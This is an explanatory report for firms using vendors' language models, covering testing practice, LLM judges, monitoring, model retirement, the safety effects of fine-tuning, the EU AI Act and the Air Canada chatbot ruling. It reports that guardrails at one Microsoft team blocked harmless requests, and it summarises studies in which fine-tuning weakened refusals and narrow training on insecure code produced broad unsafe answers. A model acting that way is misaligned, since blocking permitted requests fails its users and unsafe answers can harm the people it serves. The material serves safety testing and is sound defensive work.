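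Seven of the 19 interviewees thought the vendor should handle monitoring and audits. Johnson and colleagues argue instead that government employees should do most of this work because they are better placed to represent residents. A permit clerk in Everett can recognise a wrong answer about garages, but only the vendor can check whether last week's update caused it. The city could write the test questions and judge the answers, while the contract requires the vendor to run the questions after every update, send back the full results and investigate the failures.

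## How product teams test and monitor language models they did not build

Everett's contract requires its vendor to investigate failures, but a wrong answer rarely shows which part of a product caused it. Companies that build on language models struggle with this too. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on such products, and 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026).

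Most of these people used another company's model through an API. Their products included a system that writes up medical conversations, a legal research tool and a question-answering service for local government. Six of the 19 worked in organisations of up to 50 people, and seven in organisations of more than 500. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, which probably favoured people who were already interested in testing.

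### Vibe checks and nine other practices

Product teams usually started with a vibe check, an informal trial in which someone types in prompts and judges the answers by feel. It was one of ten practices that came up in the interviews.

| Practice | Example | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | A designer tries prompts and notes what feels wrong | 12 |
| User feedback | Users press thumbs up or down, or think aloud as they use the product | 17 |
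| Expert evaluation | Lawyers check the answers of a legal tool | 15 |
| Automated tests | A second model checks answers against the retrieved documents | 13 |
| Defining criteria | A team decides that "useful" means saving money or improving quality | 14 |
| Choosing measures | A team picks a single score that managers can follow | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | A data scientist links every test to a product requirement | 11 |
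| Agreeing on aims | Designers and engineers discover that they mean different things by quality | 13 |
| Documenting methods | A team writes cards that define its measures | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation | An employee makes the case for time and money | 10 |

Some vibe checks were fairly systematic. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person, and scored it out of ten in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist first tried informal prompts to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of answers for users to rate.

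Watching users could reveal things that a rating would miss. When a voice assistant did something only loosely related to a request, the engineers considered it a bug, but the user was delighted. Several interviewees doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One explained that an answer in legal research can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs down does not show which. Some teams therefore added a menu of likely complaints.

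None of the interviewees ran a full set of academic benchmarks on a finished product, and one engineer called them "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Only six documented their methods for later use. This is risky for a small firm, which can lose its whole testing method when one employee leaves.

### Results that do not lead to a repair

Van der Maden and colleagues describe five challenges, including failing to agree on what the team wanted from an evaluation (10 interviewees), being unable to define a good answer (13), not knowing which method to use (13), and lacking equipment and people (10). One team chose to measure groundedness, one of GDS's criteria for GOV.UK Chat, because colleagues objected to it least. Some teams launched without any evaluation.

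The fifth and most common challenge is what the researchers call the results-actionability gap, in which a team has results but cannot tell what to change. Sometimes the result is too vague. When a young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, the team accepted her criticism but did not know whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Other results are precise but have too many possible causes. A score of 4.6 out of ten could reflect the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, the search settings or some combination.

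One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer she got was to monitor the trend. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another interviewee described teams that learned of a problem late, launched anyway and never returned to it.

The researchers treat two problems as one gap, but the problems need different remedies. A team that has never agreed when to withdraw a product needs to decide, ideally before it sees the score, while a team that wants to repair the product but cannot find the fault needs to run an experiment.

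### Finding the cause of 20 failures

Suppose the vendor of the heat-pump firm's assistant tests it on 100 questions, and it fails 20. For each failure, an engineer finds the right document by hand and gives it to the model, bypassing the search but keeping the prompt and model the same. The assistant then passes 14 of the 20.

In those 14 cases, retrieval probably missed the right passage, returned only part of it or buried it among irrelevant ones. If the vendor could make retrieval perfect without spoiling any of the 80 correct answers, the score would rise from 80 to 94, so retrieval is a good place to start.

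The other six failed even with the right document, so a better search alone would probably not fix them. The prompt might require answers too short to mention an exception, or the model might misread a table of warranty periods. The document could also be ambiguous, or the test set could contain a wrong answer, both of which someone at the heat-pump firm could check in a few minutes.

The experiment leaves much unsettled, including how many of the passes were due to chance. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and one of van der Maden's interviewees described output that worked "two times in five". If the assistant normally gets a question right 60% of the time, then after failing it once it still has a 60% chance of passing an unchanged rerun. If five of the 20 would pass on an unchanged rerun, the documents account for only about nine of the 14 passes.

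Supplying a document by hand corrects the search, but it also removes the irrelevant passages and may give the model a whole page instead of the paragraph the search would have supplied. A real search is unlikely to do as well.

An error can also have more than one cause. A stronger model might have answered correctly from an incomplete passage, and a prompt telling the assistant to say when the rule was missing might have turned some of the 14 wrong answers into refusals. The experiment shows that one repair works, but there may be cheaper ones. A few more tests would narrow down the possibilities.

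| Next test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Rerun the 20 questions several times with no changes | How many pass by chance |
| Read the passages that the search returned for the 14 | Whether it missed the right passage or buried it |
| Rerun the six with a new prompt and the same model | Whether the wording of the prompt is at fault |
| Rerun the six with another model and the original prompt | Whether the model is at fault |
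| Rerun all 100 after each repair | Whether the repair broke an answer that used to pass |

Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the date, the effect and whether they kept the change. Before building a component, a team can also write down how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what they could adjust. The advice comes from teams that seemed to be coping well, and the researchers did not test it. Changing one thing at a time can miss fixes that work only in combination, but it requires only a spreadsheet.

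The heat-pump firm cannot bypass its vendor's search, but it can try a rough version of the experiment by pasting the right paragraph into the question. A wrong answer proves little, because the search will still run and may add irrelevant passages. A correct answer gives the firm something specific to report to the vendor.

### Small firms in the research

Large companies have many of the same problems. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them about language models. Fewer than 3% of the people they emailed replied. Of those who answered, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, and 36.3% agreed that their teams lacked proper evaluation methods. (Van der Maden and colleagues misreport the second figure as the share of teams that had such methods.)

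The study includes no small firms, and Microsoft's teams have help that small firms lack. The Microsoft teams share testing tools and lists of blocked content, and many ask data scientists to write their tests. Every team interviewed released new features in stages, first to colleagues and then to wider groups.

Small organisations are better represented in the interviews for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Five of the 18 interviewees worked in small organisations and three on open-source projects. The researchers also surveyed 86 developers, and reported the respondents' experience but not the size of their employers. The study covers image and speech models as well as language models.

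Gao and colleagues compared the developers' concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a system's output, ranked last among the developers' concerns but appeared in 30.9% of the incidents. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. In van der Maden's study, 17 of 19 people said they collected feedback, which is consistent with the survey because a thumbs-down button mostly measures satisfaction rather than safety.

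Deng and colleagues give the most optimistic account. Their review of 161 studies found a shift from improvised work by enthusiasts to established procedures and specialist jobs. Fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups worse than others, had become routine for some developers by 2023 or later. But the review's overview sorts participants by country, not by size of employer. A ten-person firm is unlikely to hire a responsible-AI engineer, and its progress may depend more on whether somebody has time to maintain a test set.

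### Growing a test set from failures

A team can start with a few test questions and add one whenever the product fails. Lee and Kahng (2026) built this method into software, which they describe in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*.

One example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions. A customer preparing for job applications asks how to manage a credit score, and the chatbot refuses because the question mentions employment. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and notes that questions about credit scores are in scope even when they mention a job. The testing software then generates three similar questions, perhaps about renting a flat, so the developer can check whether the rule holds more widely. It suggests a new line for the prompt, adds all the questions to the test set and reruns the whole set.

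The three extra questions discourage a fix that works only for the original wording. Rerunning the old questions can show that the new line has made the chatbot answer questions about job interviews.

Lee and Kahng tested the software on 16 people recruited through university mailing lists, who had up to ten minutes to write rules for moderating online comments. The participants did the task once with the full software and once with a simpler version that left them to invent their own examples. They built test sets of 14 examples on average with the full version, compared with eight with the simpler one. The model's decisions also matched the participants' judgements better on 20 comments outside the test set, with an average F1 score of 0.69 instead of 0.56. The experiment was short and the participants already knew something about AI, so the benefit for a busy shop owner could be smaller.

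Past failures are harder than everyday questions, so a team needs a separate sample of everyday questions to estimate how often the product is right. It should also set some questions aside while it edits the prompt, as Lee and Kahng did with the 20 comments. Otherwise, the prompt may work well only on the questions the team used to edit it.

People's time limits how often a team can test a model. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that three developers would spend an hour or two trying about 100 queries, then settle on the prompt if the answers looked good. Another said that proper human review was possible only about once a month. By comparison, Lee and Kahng's software graded 50 answers in 3.4 seconds when it processed 20 at once.

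### When one model can grade another

That speed came from using an LLM as a judge. At Microsoft, 50.6% of respondents had tried this method, but 65.6% agreed that evaluations by language models were unreliable. Some teams used a model to check the syntax of code, although an ordinary program can do that with certainty.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research in which strong LLM judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. But agreement varies with the task, and judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. In one of the studies it cites, two small judges gave nearly the same scores each time a test was repeated, but those scores were only weakly related to people's. Consistent scores therefore don't prove that a judge is right.

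Language models used as judges are easier to trust for simple checks than for specialist work. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that they are a workable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several models with a legal expert on 30 documents and found mostly fair agreement at best, though the sample was too small for a reliable estimate.

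A model used as a judge can also grade human writing well and model output badly. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer when people had written the answers, but failed it, against the same expert's marks, when language models had written them. The sample of reviewers was small, but the result matters to product teams because they are grading model output. Judges agreed best with people on criteria with a clear structure, so "Does the answer say that the warranty lasts two years?" is probably a better instruction than "Is this a good answer?"

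How often a judge should agree with people depends on how often people agree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. That makes 68% respectable on that task, but it would be poor on warranty questions, where two of the heat-pump firm's technicians should nearly always agree.

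A judge can agree with human graders on most answers and still miss the errors that matter most. In the earlier example, a judge that passed every answer would agree with a correct human grader on 80 of the 100 and miss all 20 failures. A team should therefore give the judge answers that people have already marked wrong and count how many it catches. The team should repeat this check when it changes the judge's model or instructions. Using a judge from a different provider can reduce the risk of favouritism.

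### The cost of watching real conversations

Teams monitoring an assistant must judge its replies to questions that come without a reference answer. At Microsoft, privacy rules prevent developers from reading many customers' conversations. About a quarter of respondents (24.8%) had tried having a language model assess live conversations and report only the scores. Teams also count how often the assistant apologises, or whether users keep the text it produces. These signals are easy to collect but weak, since people may keep a wrong answer if it looks right.

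A small firm may be allowed to read its logs but have nobody to read them. Gao's survey respondents agreed strongly that they lacked both staff for safety work (4.26 on a five-point scale) and adequate monitoring systems (4.20).

Suppose a firm's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a month, and each takes three minutes to check. Reading a random 100 would take five hours. An LLM judge could score all 2,000, but if it flagged 10% of them, reading those 200 would take ten hours. If the firm had only five hours, it could read 60 flagged conversations and 40 random ones. The flagged ones should contain more errors, but the random ones give the firm some chance of noticing errors that the judge misses.

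Complaints can also appear in places the team does not monitor. One Microsoft team learned from a user's blog post that its guardrails were blocking harmless requests.

### When the provider retires the model

Providers often let customers choose a dated version of a model, which protects them from unannounced changes. Once the provider shuts that version down, every request to it fails, so even a product that passed every test can stop working.

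OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down in the API on 14 January 2027. It gave customers 92 days' notice, about half the promised minimum, and does not explain the shorter notice in its list of retirements. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals tool, which customers could use to compare models, to close on 30 November 2026, midway through the notice period.

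Employees who use ChatGPT directly may get even less warning. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions) until 3 April.

Many developers replace a retired model only after it has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public GitHub code for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Among the genuine late changes that two coders examined, 40% repaired a live service, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. The sample leaves out companies' private code and projects that never replaced their model.

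Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. The Assistants API changes required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

A model's shutdown does not always produce an obvious error. One application for identifying dog breeds began answering "Golden Retriever" every time, because its code replaced the model's error message with a fixed reply. Developers can prevent this by having the application report the failure, and they can check for shutdown dates automatically through OpenAI's API. Kim also found that 94% of the applications had the model's name written into their source code. Keeping the name in a settings file would make it easier to switch models.

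Changing the model's name in the code is quick, but the new model may respond differently to the old instructions. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines of code to switch models, and those with a document search needed 155. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, which makes a search tool for businesses, had to rework its prompts as it moved through several GPT versions, and built a set of tests for future moves. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's sample mentioned such a test suite.

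A firm that buys a finished product will not receive the model provider's emails, so it needs its vendor to tell it the shutdown date, ideally under a notice clause like the one suggested for Everett.

### Whether informal checks are enough

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and deserve support, whereas earlier researchers mostly saw manual testing as a burden or a stopgap. A general-purpose model's benchmark scores reveal little about how it will perform in a particular product. The model's answers vary, and people can reasonably disagree about which is best. Familiar measures often don't show how to fix a problem, and new testing tools can take more time to learn than they seem to save.

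This argument is convincing for a creative writing assistant, since no answer key can show whether a character sounds real. It is less convincing for the heat-pump firm, because a warranty either covers a part or it does not. Many of the riskiest questions, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, also have right answers that someone can write down in advance.

The popularity of vibe checks is weak evidence that they work. Teams may rely on them because they have no time for anything else, and the researchers did not measure how many failures the checks missed. The results also depend on who does the checking, as the team with the patronising chatbot discovered. A few dozen prompts can easily miss a fault that affects one answer in 100, as the arithmetic for GOV.UK Chat showed. One of van der Maden's interviewees, who worked on medical documentation, warned that a single wrong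 word could negate a whole clinical report.

When a Microsoft team changes its model, it has to rerun its tests, carry out red-teaming and get approval from an internal safety board before comparing the new version with the old one on real users. A five-person company cannot do all of that, and it would be excessive for a tool that suggests headlines.

Another interviewee said that the right evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". For low-risk drafting, an informal check by several people may be enough. If a wrong answer could cause someone to lose money or a legal right, or harm their health, the team should also have a written test set, an expert to grade the answers and a minimum score for launch. The heat-pump firm could let its assistant book appointments after a few informal trials, but leave warranty questions to its staff until the assistant has passed a formal test.

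## Fine-tuning another company's model

If better prompts and search still do not produce the answers a team wants, the team can fine-tune the model on its own examples. The original provider may never have tested the resulting model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data to make assistants for attorneys.

### When to fine-tune

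Suppose the heat-pump firm wants its assistant to quote the current warranty terms and write in a friendlier tone. The firm also wants to sort technicians' service reports into its own 60 fault codes. The warranty terms belong in the documents the assistant searches. The firm can correct a document in a minute, whereas the vendor would have to retrain a fine-tuned model, which might still mix up the old and new terms. A line in the system prompt and a few sample replies are usually enough to set the tone.

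The fault codes are a much better case for fine-tuning. Technicians have already coded thousands of old reports, and the answer always has the same form. The vendor could instead put examples of all 60 codes in the prompt, but the model would have to process them with every request, making each request slower and more expensive.

A team should try cheaper methods before fine-tuning. GOV.UK Chat reached 90% accuracy without it. A fine-tuned model also needs more maintenance, because the team has to repeat the training when it moves to a new base model.

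### How the training works

A training example usually has three parts: a system prompt, a user's message and the answer the firm wants. For the fault codes, the message would be a technician's report and the answer would be the code. The software calculates how probable the model considers that answer, then adjusts the weights to make it more probable. In symbols, it looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

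Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and a the desired answer. If the model gives the right code a probability of 10%, that example adds 2.3 to the total, and at 90% it adds only 0.1. The formula has no term for anything else the model used to do well, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. A model stores its weights in grids called matrices. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, or 4.2 million weights, LoRA might train one matrix of 2,048 by 16 and another of 16 by 2,048. Multiplying these two gives a full-sized matrix of adjustments to add to the original, but together they contain only 65,536 weights, 1.6% as many as the original.

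Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used LoRA and a consumer graphics card to train less than half a percent of the weights of three small models. Switching off the weights that LoRA adds restores the original model, which makes the two easy to compare. But the added weights affect every answer, so even a small number can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

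### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

The best-known warning about the side effects of fine-tuning is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that the providers' policies prohibit and had GPT-4 score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

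After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both models. Departing from the recommended training settings generally raised Llama 2's rate further, so a team without a specialist should keep to the defaults. Adding 500 examples that included refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

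Training on one narrow task can also cause misbehaviour far outside it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to produce insecure code and found that it also gave unsafe answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, so a test with only a few questions could miss it.

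Few firms would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but a software company that trains one on its own old code might do so by accident. Fraser and colleagues cite other research in which a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless training set did damage. Before using past work for training, a firm should therefore check it for errors and remove customers' personal details.

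Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions. They saved 150 versions of the models at different stages and gave each one 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers substantially increased compliance in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme example, two Llama models trained the same way on the same data complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. They differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples.

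The team also tested whether the training process itself caused the rise in compliance. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, compliance rose far less. This suggests that the main cause is unfamiliar content or formatting in the original answers. A firm might reduce the problem by having the base model draft the training answers and staff correct them, although the experiment did not test corrected drafts.

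Complying with an unsafe request is not always harmful. For example, one Llama reply that counted as compliance was essentially harmless. Some medical, legal and financial advice also counts as unsafe under the benchmark, though a law firm may want its model to give legal advice.

### Legal, financial and medical models

Everyday instructions only roughly resemble a firm's own data. Paramkusham used data closer to what a specialist firm might have: medical exam questions, court cases and contracts, and financial questions and news. Each model trained on up to 15,000 examples from one field. The table shows the two models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The third, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 test requests even before fine-tuning. The truthfulness score comes from questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

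| Model and field | Harmful requests not refused, before and after | Truthfulness score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 1.5% → 11.8% | 53.1 → 46.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | 1.5% → 2.2% | 53.1 → 52.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 1.5% → 4.3% | 53.1 → 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 8.5% → 13.3% | 43.4 → 40.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, law | 8.5% → 10.2% | 43.4 → 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 8.5% → 11.2% | 43.4 → 45.6 |

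Most of these changes are modest, and two of the truthfulness scores improved. An earlier version of the study reported that Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of requests after legal training. That figure was wrong because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the model's output used a curly one. The corrected figure is 10.2%.

Paramkusham also tried to protect the models by adding general conversations from a public safety dataset to the fine-tuning data. The share of requests that the two models failed to refuse was then, on average, 9.6 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the added conversations were helpful answers, whereas the data that had worked for Qi and colleagues paired harmful requests with refusals. The results were also erratic. Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of requests after three runs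 on financial data that differed only in the random seed.

Fine-tuning models for medicine has had mixed effects on safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared Qwen3 models with II-Medical versions fine-tuned from them. After fine-tuning, the safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

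*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety measure. One measure used pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. The fine-tuned model made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 of 40 for the base. With so few pairs, two equally biased models would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

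*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found almost no difference in overall risk between three medical models and three general ones. All six had an average risk between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, as graded by language models. Each medical model reduced at least one concrete risk, such as unsafe dosing advice, but some became more overconfident.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

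Most of these experiments used small open-weight models, so they are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would change a much larger one. They do show that a medical or legal label is no evidence of safety. Weaker refusals also matter more in some products than in others. A program that accepts only one of the 60 fault codes as output can discard anything else the model writes, but a public chatbot has no such limit.

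### What a firm inherits from the base model

A firm that fine-tunes another company's model also depends on decisions it had no part in. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways this can cause trouble.

Errors in explanations can compound when a tool combines several companies' models. A hiring tool might use one company's software to read CVs and another's to score the results. When a rejected applicant asks what would have changed the decision, the employer's vendor combines the other companies' explanations with its own, because it cannot examine their models. Each explanation estimates how much a small change in the input would alter the output, and the vendor multiplies these estimates together. If two estimates are each 10% too high, the result is 21% too high (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), and with three it is 33% too high.

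Hopkins and colleagues proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the combined explanations with explanations made with access to the whole system. The two generally differed more as the chains grew longer and each model drew on more suppliers. People following the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. A vendor could query the other companies' models directly, but this might take hundreds or thousands of requests per explanation.

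In the second case, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier may learn to judge by the background. The researchers treated the background as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute such as race, and trained base models to meet different fairness rules. They then fine-tuned these models under separate fairness rules. Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness. Even so, the more strictly the base model had followed its rule, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model generally had to give up to reach a given level of fairness.

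Hopkins and colleagues stress that any choice by the provider could have similar effects, so this is not an argument against making base models fair. Bird classifiers also differ greatly from language models. Still, the result is a reason to try two base models before choosing one, because more fine-tuning may not fix a problem that began with the provider.

### A before-and-after check

A small team can measure the side effects of fine-tuning by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same questions. Besides its usual test set, the team needs requests that the model should refuse, some from a public benchmark and some specific to its service. A heat-pump firm, for example, might include a customer's request to override a safety cut-off. The team also needs harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to tell whether refrigerant is leaking, because a model that refuses everything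 would pass a test containing only requests it should refuse.

The check could then go as follows:

1. Decide how many new failures would stop the launch.
2. Run both models with the same system prompt and the settings planned for the live service.
3. Repeat the run two or three times, since the answers can vary.
4. Read every reply that changed, and a sample of those that did not.
5. Repeat the whole check after any further fine-tuning, even on the same data.

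Reading the replies matters because an automatic score can be badly wrong, as the curly apostrophes showed. With 100 requests, two models and three runs, there are 600 replies. At 30 seconds each, one person could read them all in five hours.

Suppose the original model answers 2 of the 100 requests it should refuse, and the fine-tuned model answers the same 2 and 8 more. If fine-tuning made no difference, each of the 8 changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and the chance of all 8 being in the same direction would be under 1% (2 × 0.5⁸), so the team should take the result seriously. In a different test where 5 requests changed for the worse and 3 for the better, the difference could easily be due to chance.

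If the fine-tuned model fails, the team can add examples of refusals to the training data, train the model less, or go back to the original model and write a better prompt. Guardrails can catch some unsafe replies, but the team should test the guardrails too.

### What providers screen

When a firm fine-tunes through a provider's own service, the provider can inspect the training examples. OpenAI was already doing this in 2023, but its screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. A GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so better screening was possible at the time. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and the company may have strengthened its screening since.

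Stricter screening would catch more harmful data, but it would require the provider to examine customer records that may be confidential. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety and still pass every check for toxic content. A provider could catch this weakening by testing the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. If a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers, however, the provider cannot inspect the data or the resulting model.

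### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes a model takes on these duties only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes and new training data.

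Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. For a large language model it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are essentially the weights and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, is:

- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
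- **One-third threshold:** 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- **Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens:** 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A set of 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains 10 million tokens. Fine-tuning on it once takes less than a millionth of the original compute, and the firm would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model that the Act does not class as a systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 700 billion tokens for a model of this size.

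The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August 2026 the EU AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information.

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is practical because a firm can calculate it before training, without a laboratory. It is also a reasonable guide to capabilities, because making a model much more capable across many tasks usually takes a lot of further training.

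But the amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it weakens a model's refusals. In Paramkusham's study, the rate at which Gemma failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 11.8% after three passes through 9,502 medical examples of at most 512 tokens each. Training on that data, under 15 million tokens in total, takes far less compute than the threshold.

A lower threshold would not be a good solution. To cover a case like Gemma's, the Commission would have to set the threshold so low that it included almost everyone who fine-tunes, including the firm with its fault codes. They would all have to produce documents about copyright and training data, which would not restore the model's refusals. A before-and-after test addresses the problem directly and takes a small firm about a day. The firm may have other duties under the Act for the finished product, however little compute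 it used.

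## Wrong answers and deleted data at companies using AI

Testing does not catch every failure, and someone has to pay for any damage that results. A well-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

### The refund Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it does not accept such claims after the trip.

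Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied for the refund within a week and kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The employee added that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

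The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

- **Duty of care:** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a customer.
- **A false or misleading statement:** The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
- **Negligence:** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance:** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
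- **Loss:** Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if the full fare had been the only option.

Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The damages look $10 too low. The tribunal put the two fares at $1,630.36, but its own figures add up to $1,640.36.)

An employee could have found the error by asking the chatbot one question about each rule on the bereavement page. One of the first questions a grieving traveller would ask is whether they can apply after the trip.

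### How far the ruling reaches

The decision does not establish that the chatbot used a foundation model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the bot used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the wrong reply in advance, as staff did for the IRS chatbot. The reasoning would apply in either case, because the tribunal held that the source of the information on the website made no difference.

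The Air Canada decision came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and courts do not have to follow it. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clear clause could have protected the company. A disclaimer like New York's might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer. But the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another, which many disclaimers ask them to do.

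The ruling does not settle what a vendor would owe. If the heat-pump firm's assistant promises a customer a free repair, the customer can bring a claim against the firm. Whether the firm can recover any compensation it pays from its vendor depends on their contract, and a standard subscription may offer much less protection than Everett's indemnity.

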